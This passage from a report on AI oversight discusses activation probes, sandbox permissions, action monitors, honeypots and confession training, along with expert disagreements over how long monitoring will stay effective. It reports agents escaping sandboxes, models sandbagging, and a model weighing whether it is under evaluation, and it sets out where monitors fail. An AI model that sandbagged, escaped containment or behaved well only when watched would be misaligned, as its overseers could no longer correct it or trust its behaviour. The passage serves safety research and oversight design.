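A probe on a model's activations can work even when the model writes nothing, because the network still has to compute whatever the model does. Probes also need little extra compute if the developer already runs the model, as the cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed. They would be especially useful for detecting sandbagging, which OpenAI's monitors rarely caught in Astra.

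But those cascades were used to detect requests that people could label in advance. Nobody has a large set of real scheming cases to train a probe on, and a probe trained on staged cases may learn to detect signs of the staging instead. UK AISI warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Customers usually cannot use probes unless they host the model themselves or the provider runs the probes for them.

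Tighter permissions reduce the harm an undetected agent can do. After its July incident, UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work. But a test that gives an agent fewer tools than a real attacker has may underestimate what an attacker could do.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that AI companies have locked systems down faster than they have improved their ability to detect a loss of control, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see. This is a fair warning about unknown gaps. OpenAI, for instance, learned only through detection that Artifactory was a way onto the internet. Permissions also don't stop an agent from doing permitted work badly.

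But a stronger sandbox also helps detection, because it forces an agent to do more before it escapes and so gives even an action-only monitor more to detect. UK AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An operator may therefore do more good by moving some money from reading weak evidence to making misconduct more laborious.

### What the experts could not agree on

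UK AISI had expected written reasoning to become a weaker guide. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations. According to Taylor's (2026) summary, the report concluded that reasoning was the most informative thing to monitor but was under significant pressure, and that actions provided a minimum level of oversight that was not enough by itself. It also found that methods for examining a model's internals were promising but too immature to replace what might be lost. The report identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate.

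In a personal comment, Taylor said oversight was still "pretty decent" in May, because people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad. The experts disagreed on several questions about how long that would last.

One open question is whether latent reasoning will take over. A model with latent reasoning passes numbers from one step to the next instead of words, so it can think at length without producing text. If such designs become standard, reading reasoning traces will become nearly useless for many tasks, and money spent on better reasoning monitors will bring only short-lived benefits. If they remain marginal, written reasoning will become a weaker guide more slowly, and the decline will depend more on pretraining. Astra's limited use of recurrent depth is a small step towards such designs, but the model still writes out long reasoning on hard tasks.

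The experts also differed over non-human concepts, which are ideas that a model uses but people have no words for. A trace containing such concepts could be complete and accurate and still mean little to a reader. Probes might miss them too, because people can build a probe only for something they have thought to define. Action monitoring would be affected least, because people can recognize a deleted database without understanding the agent's reasoning.

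A third dispute concerned honeypots, tests that offer a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Researchers use them to collect bad runs without ordering a model to misbehave. Using honeypots would remove one of the main weaknesses of the experiments described earlier, but a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. In 96 percent of runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. This finding gives the doubters a stronger case than they had in May, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway.

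Finally, the experts disagreed about whether training a model to be open about its behavior will carry over to real use. Many thought such training could become a central part of oversight once models no longer need to write their reasoning down. One version teaches models to confess what they have done. But a model might learn to be open only where it expects someone to check, and the developer would see the same good results in training either way. To tell the difference, the developer would need other evidence of what the model did, such as an action log that the model cannot alter.
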